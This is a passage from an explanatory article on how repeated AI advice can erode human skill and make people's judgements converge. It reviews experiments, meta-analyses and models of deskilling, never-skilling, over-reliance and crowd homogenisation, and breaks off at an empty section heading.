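# How repeated AI advice can erode human skill and make human knowledge more alike

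## What a person adds to an AI's advice, and how it can be lost

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system suggests an answer and a person decides whether to accept, change or ignore it. For example, a doctor might watch a colonoscopy on a screen where software outlines possible growths, an accountant might check entries that a program has filled in, or a novelist might ask a chatbot for plot ideas. Psychologists call the person's part "advice-taking", as they do when the adviser is human.

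A person adds to an AI's advice when they know something the AI does not, or at least make different mistakes. Repeated use of AI advice could erode that contribution in two ways. People may lose skills, or never develop them, because the AI does the work that used to give them practice. People who consult the same system may also move closer to its answers, and so to each other's. Neither outcome is certain, since people also learn from good advice. The potential loss depends on what a person contributes in the first place, which is least obvious when the AI is more accurate than the person.

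### Why a less accurate person can still help

Suppose an AI and a person each judge whether 100 scans show a disease. Working alone, the AI is right on 80 and the person on 70. Based on those totals, always following the AI's advice seems sensible. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a person who always follows a better AI will do better than they would alone, but that, ethics and law aside, it is then unclear why the person is involved.

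The totals conceal which cases each of them gets wrong. Suppose the person is right on 12 of the AI's 20 errors. The 100 cases then divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| **AI wrong** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Both are wrong on only 8 cases, so a perfect way of choosing between the two answers would get 92 right. The 12 cases in the lower left, which the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, are the person's unique human knowledge. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg would know that the prediction is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) still calls such cases "broken legs".

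The 12 AI errors that the person can catch matter far more here than the person's 70 correct answers. If all 20 of the AI's errors fell among the person's 30, the person would be just as accurate but could add nothing. If the two made their errors independently, the person would catch 14 of the 20, so the example assumes that their errors overlap slightly more than they would by chance.

In practice, how much human and AI errors overlap varies a great deal with the task. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label the same 4,800 pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a program's, against about 0.7 between two people's, so a program gave a more independent second opinion than another person did. Language models are not always as independent. Byun and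 Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that the errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but only at 0.22 on the results of 43 survey experiments.

Byun and Wilder also worked out how such overlap affects someone who does not know exactly how good the AI is. Let γ be the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and *n* the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. In their model, the person can count on a gain from the AI only if γ < δ × *n*. A good forecaster has a small *n*, so even modest shared error means they can't count on a gain. A weak forecaster still can, but the AI is then making up for their poor forecasts, which is closer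 to replacing the person than to helping.

### Strong complementarity, and how often people reach it

Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, defines strong complementarity as joint performance minus the better of the two alone:

strong complementarity = joint score − max(person alone, AI alone)

In the 100 cases, the pair therefore has to score more than 80, which is what the AI scores alone. A pair that scores 78 does better than the person alone, who scores 70, but still does worse than the AI. Researchers call it augmentation when the pair passes the easier test of beating the person alone.

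The joint score equals the AI's 80, plus the AI errors that the person corrects, minus the right AI answers that the person overrules. Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the result depends on whether each side corrects the other's errors. The person and the AI disagree on 34 cases, with the person right on 12 and the AI right on 22. Settling those 34 by coin toss would give a joint score of about 75, worse than the AI alone. If the person holds firm on 9 of the 12 and gives way on 18 of the 22, the joint score is 85. To beat the AI's score, the person therefore needs knowledge that the AI lacks and some sense of when to trust it.

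People often lack the second. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of the research on chatbots. On average, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. Results varied greatly around that last average. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, as in the 100 cases, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54.

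Two tasks from one study in that collection show the contrast. Both used the same interface, and the AI scored 73% on each. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. This is a hypothesis about why the averages differ, and their data cannot show whether it is right. If it is, a person who loses skill can correct fewer of the AI's errors and also gets worse at recognising them.

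The newest figures show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search and screen the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few experimenters test the AI by itself. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The paper's estimates do not establish how collaboration affects learning or skill retention over time.

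The 12 cases are still real. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had a statistical formula choose the answer by weighting each human and machine judgement by how confident its giver was. They tested this on blurred photographs and on a task of telling real neuroscience findings from altered ones. The machines mostly outperformed the people, but adding people improved every team of machines. The researchers deliberately used models and test items on which the machines' lead was modest, and they concede that a partner cannot improve a teammate who is never wrong. Still, the human judgements contained information that the machines' judgements lacked, and a formula could use it.

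One reason people do worse than a formula is double counting. For example, a doctor reads a worrying blood test, then sees an AI recommendation based on the same test and treats it as fresh evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically and finds that it can make a person do worse with a weak AI than with none. The model also implies that if the AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually outperform the pair. A person's contribution can therefore shrink while the person stays just as able, because a better AI has stopped making some of the 20 errors. A fall in unique human knowledge over the years is not enough to show that people have lost skill.

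The choice of baseline can also mislead. Heydari gives the example of a pair whose score drops from 90 to 85 while the person's unaided score drops from 80 to 70. Measured against the person alone, the benefit of the AI has grown from 10 points to 15, though both scores have fallen. If the AI alone scores a steady 75, strong complementarity stays at 10.

### Four different ways to lose it

The complaint that AI makes people worse at their work can refer to any of four things, and each can happen without the rest.

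**Deskilling** is the loss of an ability a person once had, and it shows when the person works without the AI. Scientific American's June 2026 article *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When the system was no longer available, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They would have forgotten them even if the software had always been right, so deskilling can happen without bad advice. The best-known possible case in medicine involves a group of Polish doctors who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

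**Never-skilling** is the failure to acquire an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Scientific American also reports a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learnt, the assisted half averaged 50% and the others 67%. None of the engineers had lost a skill they already had, and a single exercise doesn't show what happens over a career. Testing people before and after they use AI would not reveal this kind of harm, because they never had the skill to begin with. Detecting it requires comparing them with people who learnt without the AI.

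**Over-reliance** is accepting AI advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. It happens while the AI is in use. Campagner and colleagues list the eight possible combinations of right and wrong for the person, the AI and the final decision. Over-reliance is the one in which the person is right but the AI and the final decision are wrong. In the 100 cases, it can occur only in the 12 where the newcomer is right and the AI is wrong. A newcomer who follows the AI on every case gets all 12 wrong and scores 80. Without the AI, the newcomer scores 70 again, because their skills have not changed.

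A person whose skill has faded may no longer be right on those 12 cases, and under this definition, accepting the AI's wrong answers then no longer counts as over-reliance. Deskilling can therefore lower measured over-reliance. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, sensibly list misplaced trust and the erosion of ability as separate risks.

**Homogenization** means that people's answers, ideas or knowledge become more alike, so it can be seen only by comparing people. Heydari cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI suggestions improved writers' individual stories but also made the stories more alike. This didn't require any of the writers to become worse at writing. Similarly, suppose two colleagues each catch 12 of the AI's 20 errors and together catch all 20. If they come to catch the same 12, each still catches as many as before,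 but together they now miss 8. Colleagues can also become both less skilled and less alike if each forgets something different.

People's answers can become more alike because they have learned more, as when an AI teaches a whole class the right answer to a question. This learning is upskilling, a gain in what people can do without the AI. Convergence is a problem when people adopt the AI's mistakes.

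### Two older versions of the worry

Concern about machines and skill is much older than AI. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), traced the degradation of craft work to the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Taylor. Managers gathered workers' knowledge, planned each task in advance and handed it back as simple instructions, which separated the conception of work from its execution. In Braverman's reading, they wanted control, along with cheaper workers who needed less training. Taylor argued that the labourer would move up to the machinist's job and the machinist to something better, and defenders of automation still make this argument. *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024), a retrospective, treats the book as the founding text of a school of research on work, but argues that capitalism has changed too much for a return to its original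 thesis. Braverman's account is useful for understanding AI advice because it shows how a job can lose its skill when the thinking is done elsewhere, even if the worker stays. The managers he described intended that result, but a doctor who starts using a helpful program may not.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks, describes how this loss can happen unintentionally. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only been watching may have become inexperienced. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Even watching is difficult, because the operator has to judge a machine that the company installed for being better at the job. The most reliable systems, which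 almost never need intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also saw the difference between deskilling and never-skilling, though she used neither word. Former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of 1983, and the plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Her argument does not apply unchanged to AI advice, because her operators might go months without touching the controls, while a person who takes advice still faces every case and can, in principle, think it through before looking at the suggestion. But she also considered computers that give advice, and doubted that following it would maintain anyone's skills, because an operator who does so, she wrote, "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

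## How advice from one AI makes people's answers converge

People's answers can converge within an hour of taking advice from the same AI, much faster than Bainbridge's operators lost their skill through lack of practice. The central study of this effect is *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, in which Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) combined a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. The researchers used the name of the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who share a single mind, for people who perform well individually but have lost their individuality. Their main finding is that advice made each person more accurate but reduced their unique knowledge, because people's choices moved towards the same answers.

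### An hour of labelling pictures

The experiment took place online in August 2019, with 458 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone labelled the same 100 photographs, choosing for each from ten categories, such as breeds of dog, with 13 example pictures of each category. One group of 146 people worked alone. Another 160 saw a label recommended by an image-recognition network, and the remaining 152 also saw how certain the network was. The network was right on 77 of the 100 pictures. Participants earned five cents for each picture they got right, which gave them a reason to follow good advice, but their pay did not depend on whether their mistakes matched other people's. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) later reused the data and gives details of the experiment in its appendix.

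The averages in the appendix imply that people got about 68% right on their own and about 80% with advice. Advised people also scored about three percentage points higher than the AI alone. Doing better than both the unaided person and the AI is called strong complementarity, and most human-AI pairs do not achieve it.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people alone scored 72% on the same kind of task and the AI again scored 77%. The researchers then simulated a division of labour in which the AI answered the pictures on which its confidence was fairly high, and a person who saw no advice answered the rest. These pairs averaged 87%, and only 3 of the 146 did worse than the AI alone. The participants were different, so the comparison with the 80% that advised people scored is rough,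 but it suggests that showing everyone the AI's answer leaves a lot of human knowledge unused.

The 2019 experiment also points to a reason. People in another group could hand any picture to the AI, and they scored only 74%. They delegated the pictures that seemed hard to them, but they often mistook hard pictures for easy ones, and on the hardest half of the scale they delegated roughly at random. People who can't tell which of their own answers are right will struggle to keep the right ones when an AI disagrees.

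### More accurate, with less to add

The 100 scans from the earlier example show how a person can improve and contribute less at the same time. Working alone, the person was right on 70 scans, including 12 of the AI's 20 errors. Suppose that with advice the person is right on 80 scans, but on only 4 of the AI's errors:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
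| **AI wrong** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The advice fixed 18 of the 22 mistakes the person used to make on scans the AI got right. It also led the person to drop 8 of their 12 right answers on scans the AI got wrong. The person now gets 10 more scans right, which would look like a clear success to anyone who checked only that score. But the person and the AI are now both wrong on 16 scans, up from 8, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would get 84 right, down from 92. They used to agree on 66 scans and now agree on 92.

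The model in Fügener and colleagues' appendix makes the two effects explicit. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right on a task and *h* the chance that the person would be right alone. When the AI is right, its advice fixes a share *c* of the person's mistakes. When it is wrong, its advice overturns a share *w* of the person's right answers. Then:

advised accuracy = *a* × [*h* + *c*(1 − *h*)] + (1 − *a*) × *h*(1 − *w*)

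The last term is the unique human knowledge that survives the advice. It shrinks if wrong advice ever changes a right answer (*w* > 0). The person's total accuracy still rises as long as the advice fixes more answers than it spoils, which happens when *a* × *c*(1 − *h*) is larger than (1 − *a*) × *wh*. This condition is easy to meet with an accurate AI, because most of its advice is right. In the scans, *c* is 18/22, or about 0.82, and *w* is 8/12, or about 0.67. The person follows good advice somewhat more readily than bad advice, but still loses two thirds of the correct answers they could have added.

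### Why crowds suffer more than individuals

This convergence matters most when people pool their judgements, as in a panel of doctors or a forecasting tournament. Averaging works because one person's error tends to cancel another's, but errors that everyone shares remain in the average.

Suppose *n* people estimate a number, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people correlate at *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

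variance of the average = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* people with independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the crowd is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

At *r* = 0.1, 50 people are worth about 8.5 independent ones. At *r* = 0.5 they are worth about 2, and adding more people barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*.

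Advice from a single AI raises *r* even when everyone uses it sensibly. Suppose each person's own forecast has an error variance of 1, the AI's forecast has an error variance of 0.5, and all these errors are independent. Each person does best by putting a weight of two thirds on the AI's forecast and one third on their own, which cuts their error variance from 1 to 0.33. But everyone's forecast now includes two thirds of the same AI error, so their errors correlate at 0.67, and averaging 50 of these forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent forecasts of the same accuracy would. The average of the 50 has an error variance of 0.22, compared with 0.02 without advice. In this example, advice helps crowds of up to three people, makes no difference to a crowd of four, and harms larger ones.

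*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, an INSEAD working paper, identifies the same problem, in which the AI's opinion is overrepresented in experts' consensus because it is valuable to each of them. The harm comes from adding up 50 reasonable decisions as though they were independent, whereas in the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled, a person makes a mistake about the evidence. This harm may also be hard to notice, because people don't necessarily know that their colleagues have received the same suggestion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on correlated errors in AI forecasts, describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source.

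Majority votes can go wrong more abruptly than averages. Suppose 25 people each read the 100 scans and the majority decides. On the AI's 20 errors, each unaided person has a 60% chance of being right (12 out of 20). If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right on about 17 of those 20 and nearly all of the other 80, for a total of about 96. With advice, each person's chance of being right on the AI's errors falls to 20%, so the majority is almost always wrong on those scans and the crowd's score drops to 80, even though the advice raises each person's own score from 70 to 80.

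This depends heavily on people knowing different things. If all 25 were right on the same 70 scans, the unaided crowd would score just 70 and the advice would only help. Real people's knowledge partly overlaps. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.7 between two people's judgements of pictures, so the answers of an unaided crowd can already be quite alike.

For actual crowds, Fügener and colleagues ran a simulation on their experimental data and concluded that groups with AI advice were "far less effective" than groups without it. The later appendix allows a closer look. For crowds of one to ten people drawn from the experiment, it fits a straight line relating the crowd's accuracy to the AI's certainty about a picture. At a certainty of 0.76, roughly the average for these pictures, the lines give the following scores:

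| People in the crowd | No advice | Advice | Advice and the AI's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 76% | 83% | 84% |
| 5 | 82% | 83% | 86% |
| 7 | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% | 86% |

Going from one person to ten adds about 18 points without advice and only 3 with it. The unaided crowd starts to do better than the advised one at around seven people. At ten people the gap is only about three points, so "far less effective" is too strong a description of the difference. Advice does harm mainly on pictures where the AI's certainty is low. At a certainty of 0.4, the lines show ten unaided people at 81% and ten advised people at 53%. The advised crowd does better on pictures where the AI's certainty is high.

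The researchers pass over a result in the last column. They conclude that showing the AI's certainty brought no meaningful improvement, which is right for individuals. People who saw it gave less weight to wrong advice but also slightly less to right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a crowd they don't cancel, and the lines put ten people who saw the AI's certainty about even with ten who had no advice. The estimate comes from one sample, and the appendix does not test this difference, so it is only a hint that crowds could keep much of their diversity if people knew when to doubt the AI.

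### Giving different people different advice

Wrong advice should weigh more heavily in a crowd than it does for one person. In the example of the 25 readers, right advice raises each person's chance of being right on the 80 scans the AI gets right from about 73% to 95%, but the majority was already right on nearly all of them, so the crowd gains almost nothing. Wrong advice lowers each person's chance of being right from above 50% to below it, which reverses the vote. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) concludes from a theoretical model and numerical experiments that the harm from wrong advice, relative to the benefit of right advice, grows with the size of the crowd. A system that advises a large crowd should therefore give advice less often than one that advises a single person.

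The remedy in the 2021 study follows similar reasoning. Alok Gupta, who co-wrote the study, explained it in *Smarts, Artificial and Human*, in the magazine Discovery at Carlson. The AI tracks how a person makes decisions, identifies where its advice falls short for that person, and adjusts how much advice it gives. For example, someone who is good at recognising dogs might see few suggestions about dogs, while a colleague who confuses breeds would see many. Each person keeps using their own judgment in the areas where they do better than the AI, and because those areas differ, so do the mistakes that remain. Fügener and colleagues report that such interventions performed well for both individuals and crowds. Walzner and colleagues then added crowd size to the rule and tested it on people classifying images. The revised rule reduced the harm from wrong advice and increased the crowd's accuracy.

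Personalised advice is promising but demanding. The system needs a record of how each person judges cases without help, and it has to predict where its own answers are likely to be worse than that person's. The record also has to stay current, because if someone improves or gets rusty, advice based on last year's judgements could be given on the wrong cases.

Offering several AIs instead of one is a simpler way to vary the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants advice from panels of AIs in three tasks. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the panel largely agreed, people over-relied on it. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to follow the advice. The correlation formula also applies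 to panels of AIs, so ten models that make the same errors offer little more than one. If every user sees the same panel, their answers can still converge on its majority view.

### Whether the knowledge has gone

The "Borgs" experiment measured how similar people's answers were, and how often they were right where the AI was wrong, while the AI's suggestion was on the screen. The magazine article presents the results as evidence about longer-term effects, but the experiment took participants an average of 57 minutes, and no one used the AI and then worked without it. The people without advice were a separate group who had never seen any. Participants heard how they had done only at the end, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

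Someone who chose the AI's wrong label could have done so for several reasons. They might have recognised the dog correctly but deferred to the AI, which is over-reliance and leaves their knowledge intact. They might have accepted the suggestion without looking closely at the picture, and so not used knowledge they still had. Or they might have learned a mistaken idea of what the breed looks like, and would repeat the error without the AI. Only the last is a loss of knowledge that would outlast the session, but all three produce the same data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test people on new pictures without the AI and compare their answers with those of people who had never had advice.

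*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* provides evidence that people's own knowledge survives AI advice, at least briefly. Its method records each person's forecast before they see the AI's, then shifts the crowd's final average towards or away from the average of those first forecasts. In three laboratory experiments, the adjusted average was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and often more accurate. The correction can work only because the first forecasts contain information that the final average has diluted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly reports gains from combining human and AI judgements made independently.

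Convergence does not always appear while people are using the AI, either. *AI-augmented predictions*, a study of forecasting with language-model assistants, tested whether less diverse predictions made the crowd less accurate and did not find consistent support for this. With one unusual question excluded, an assistant designed for good forecasting raised individual forecasters' accuracy by 41%, and a noisier one raised it by 29%, compared with a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. The lack of consistent evidence for a loss of diversity does not prove that there was none, but it counts against treating the picture-labelling result as a general law.

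The most direct challenge comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which did test people after taking the AI away. In two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The researchers measured each person's accuracy and how many errors people in the same group shared.

In the first experiment, novices had AI help while they trained, while they diagnosed, at both stages or at neither. Help during training made them more accurate, even when they later diagnosed without it. But it was associated with more shared errors than help during diagnosis, which limited the benefit of pooling their judgements. One might expect the opposite from the "Borgs" study, where the similarity came from advice on the screen. Possibly, novices who learn from the same AI pick up its way of reading a scan, including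 its blind spots, and keep using it when they diagnose. However, the comparison is between two ways of using AI, so it does not by itself show that training with AI made people more alike than training without it.

In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with earlier diagnoses performed better when they later made diagnoses without it. They also shared fewer errors in that later phase. If the advice had simply replaced their knowledge with the AI's answers, their unaided errors should have become more alike.

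The two studies' results may differ because their participants started with different amounts of varied experience. People who label photographs of dogs bring years of it, and an AI's suggestions can displace it. Novices who have barely seen a CT scan are likely to miss the same things for the same reasons, and an AI that draws attention to those things can remove errors they shared. The correlation formula allows for both outcomes, since advice can lower *r* as well as raise it. However, the novices could share fewer errors with one another without sharing fewer with the AI. Finding out whether they had gained unique human knowledge would require their unaided scores on the scans that the AI misread.

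## How handing over work removes the practice that keeps skill alive

The novices who had AI help diagnosing lung cancer later did better without it, but people in several other experiments did worse once the AI help was gone. One likely reason for the difference is how much of the work people still did themselves.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool, as when someone writes a shopping list or asks a chatbot to solve an equation. Offloading usually helps with the task at hand, but it can weaken skill. When the AI gives an answer, the person makes less effort and gets less practice. Their skill can then fade (deskilling) or never form (never-skilling). Being less able, they rely on the AI more and practice even less.

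### Where the chain can break

AI help seems to reduce effort. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which tasks felt shorter with AI because they took less effort. But less effort doesn't always mean less learning. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, even though they worked less hard. In a second experiment, the people who practised with AI again did better than those who practised alone, but no better than people who had only seen an AI-written cover letter that they couldn't edit. The writers apparently learned from a good example, which took little effort to read.

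*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This also gives some reason for optimism about AI, but a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can make that decision for them.

The last step, that weaker skill leads to heavier use, is harder to establish. INSEAD Knowledge describes chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They asked about 5 times per game in the first week of training and 11 times by week 12. In interviews reported by Knowledge at Wharton, students said they knew overusing the help would hurt their learning. Convenience alone could explain their growing use, so it doesn't prove that their skill had fallen.

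In surveys, heavy AI users tend to do worse on measures of critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that this does not show that their critical thinking declined. People who already struggle with a task may use AI more.

### A model of practice and decay

A simple equation shows what would happen if every link held. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that people learn from the work they do themselves and forget while the AI does it. Let *S* be a person's skill, as a percentage of the most they could reach, and *u* the share of the work they hand to the AI. Then:

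change in skill per year = *k* × [(1 − *u*)(100 − *S*) − *uS*]

The first term is learning, which slows as the person approaches their full potential. The second is forgetting. The constant *k* sets the speed of both. Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter version:

change in skill per year = *k* × [100(1 − *u*) − *S*]

Skill therefore moves towards 100(1 − *u*) and stays there. Someone who hands over half their work ends up with half their potential skill, wherever they started. With *k* = 0.3, a value the researchers use for illustration, the remaining distance halves about every 2.3 years:

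| | Start | After 2.3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert who hands over half | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Newcomer without AI | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Newcomer who hands over half | 0 | 25 | 50 |

The expert loses skill while the newcomer improves every year, but after 2.3 years both are 25 points below where they would have been without AI. The skilling effect is a person's unaided performance after a period of AI use minus what it would have been had they never used the AI. It is −25 for both people here, though only the expert would do worse on a test than before.

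The equation probably exaggerates the damage. It counts the share of work that people do themselves and ignores the amount. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year and hands over half still reads 5,000 alone, and it is hard to believe that they would lose half their skill. The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's answers, but the writers in Lira and colleagues' study clearly did.

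### When reliance settles and when it runs away

When a person hands over a fixed share of the work to the AI, their skill settles at a stable level. But if they use the AI more as they lose skill, the outcome depends on how sharply their use increases.

Under the equation, someone at 50% skill who hands over half their work stays at 50%. Suppose a long holiday lowers their skill to 45%. If they then hand over 52% of their work, their skill moves towards 48% and they start to recover. If they hand over 57%, it moves towards 43% and they keep declining. The balance is stable as long as each lost percentage point of skill raises AI use by less than one percentage point. Above that rate, a small setback can end in full dependence, while a small improvement eventually leads the person to stop using the AI.

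In Caosun and Aral's full model, whoever decides how much to use the AI weighs today's output against future skill. The result depends on whom the AI helps most. If it helps experts most, for example because experienced consultants ask it better questions, someone who loses skill gains less from the AI and uses it less, and the practice restores some of their skill. If the AI helps beginners most, someone who loses skill has more reason to use it. When this feedback is mild, AI use still settles at a stable mix, but strong feedback splits the workforce. In one example, workers who start below about a third of their potential lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential.

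Managers can make the problem worse because they may leave before the loss appears. In another example, a manager who plans three years ahead sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Skill settles at about 75% of its potential under the manager's choice and 86% under the worker's. The researchers use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where such a policy leaves workers worse off over their careers than if nobody had adopted the AI.

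Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach a starker result by assuming that people keep comparing their own results with the AI's. Measure the person's skill *S* and the AI's skill *A* from 0 to 1, and let *d* be how fast skill decays relative to learning. Apart from constants that set the speed, their two equations are:

change in skill = *S*(1 − *S*) × [(1 − *u*)(1 − *S*) − *duS*]

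change in reliance = *u*(1 − *u*) × [(1 − *S*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

The first equation resembles Caosun and Aral's. If *u* stays constant, skill settles at (1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + *du*), which is 1 − *u* when *d* = 1. In the second, reliance grows when the AI does better than the person, measured by squared error, and shrinks when the person does better.

With both equations running, the stable mix disappears. People end up either fully skilled and not using the AI, or fully dependent and without skill, depending on where they start. With *A* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, someone exactly as good as the AI becomes dependent if they start by handing over more than a third of their work, and fully skilled if they hand over less. Beginners can become dependent after even modest use. A better AI makes more people dependent and prolongs the period in which using it seems worthwhile. *Managing the Human Fallback*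 (2026) describes a related paradox, familiar from Bainbridge, in which a more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practise it.

The results are this stark partly because Huang and Vishnoi assume that anyone who practises enough will eventually beat the AI, so dependence always leads to worse results in the end. If the AI were better than people could ever become, everyone in the model would drift towards dependence, but their results while using the AI would not necessarily suffer. When the researchers let people in the model learn from the AI's answers, the dependent group kept some skill. They present the model as a guide to possible patterns and have not fitted it to real people.

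### Fractions and reading after the AI is gone

Short experiments can test individual steps in this process. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. Everyone solved a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It was already loaded with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". That group then lost access to the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

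| | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The researchers therefore compared an AI group that still contained weak solvers with a group that had lost most of them.

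The second experiment fixed this with three easy problems that everyone solved before the AI appeared. It also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same time as the AI, in case the sudden change was distracting. The two groups now had similar exclusion rates, 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points (0.45 standard deviations) to 6 (0.20). The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

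The third experiment used practice questions for the SAT, the American college admissions test. People answered five questions with AI help and then three alone. The gap was 13 points, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

The harm in the second experiment mainly affected people who asked the AI for answers. Of those with the AI, 61% said they had mainly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Similarly, in a Turkish school trial, a tutor that gave hints did much less harm than an ordinary chatbot.

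However, people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Choosing not to use the AI can't have taught them more than not having it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that didn't show on three easy problems. Some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints may have the same cause.

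These experiments also don't show that anyone lost a skill. An adult is unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Participants were told that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, and skipped problems counted as wrong. People who had just been getting instant answers may have seen little reason to work hard on the last three problems. Worse performance after 15 minutes may therefore reflect lower motivation rather than lost skill.

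Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, while the others solved about 83%. But people can attempt a problem without trying hard, and the group without AI may have been better warmed up because they had just practised on 11 similar problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking again becomes more tempting. People would then rely on the AI more even if their skill stayed the same. Paying for correct answers and retesting people a few days later would help to separate these explanations.

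### Learning a programming library

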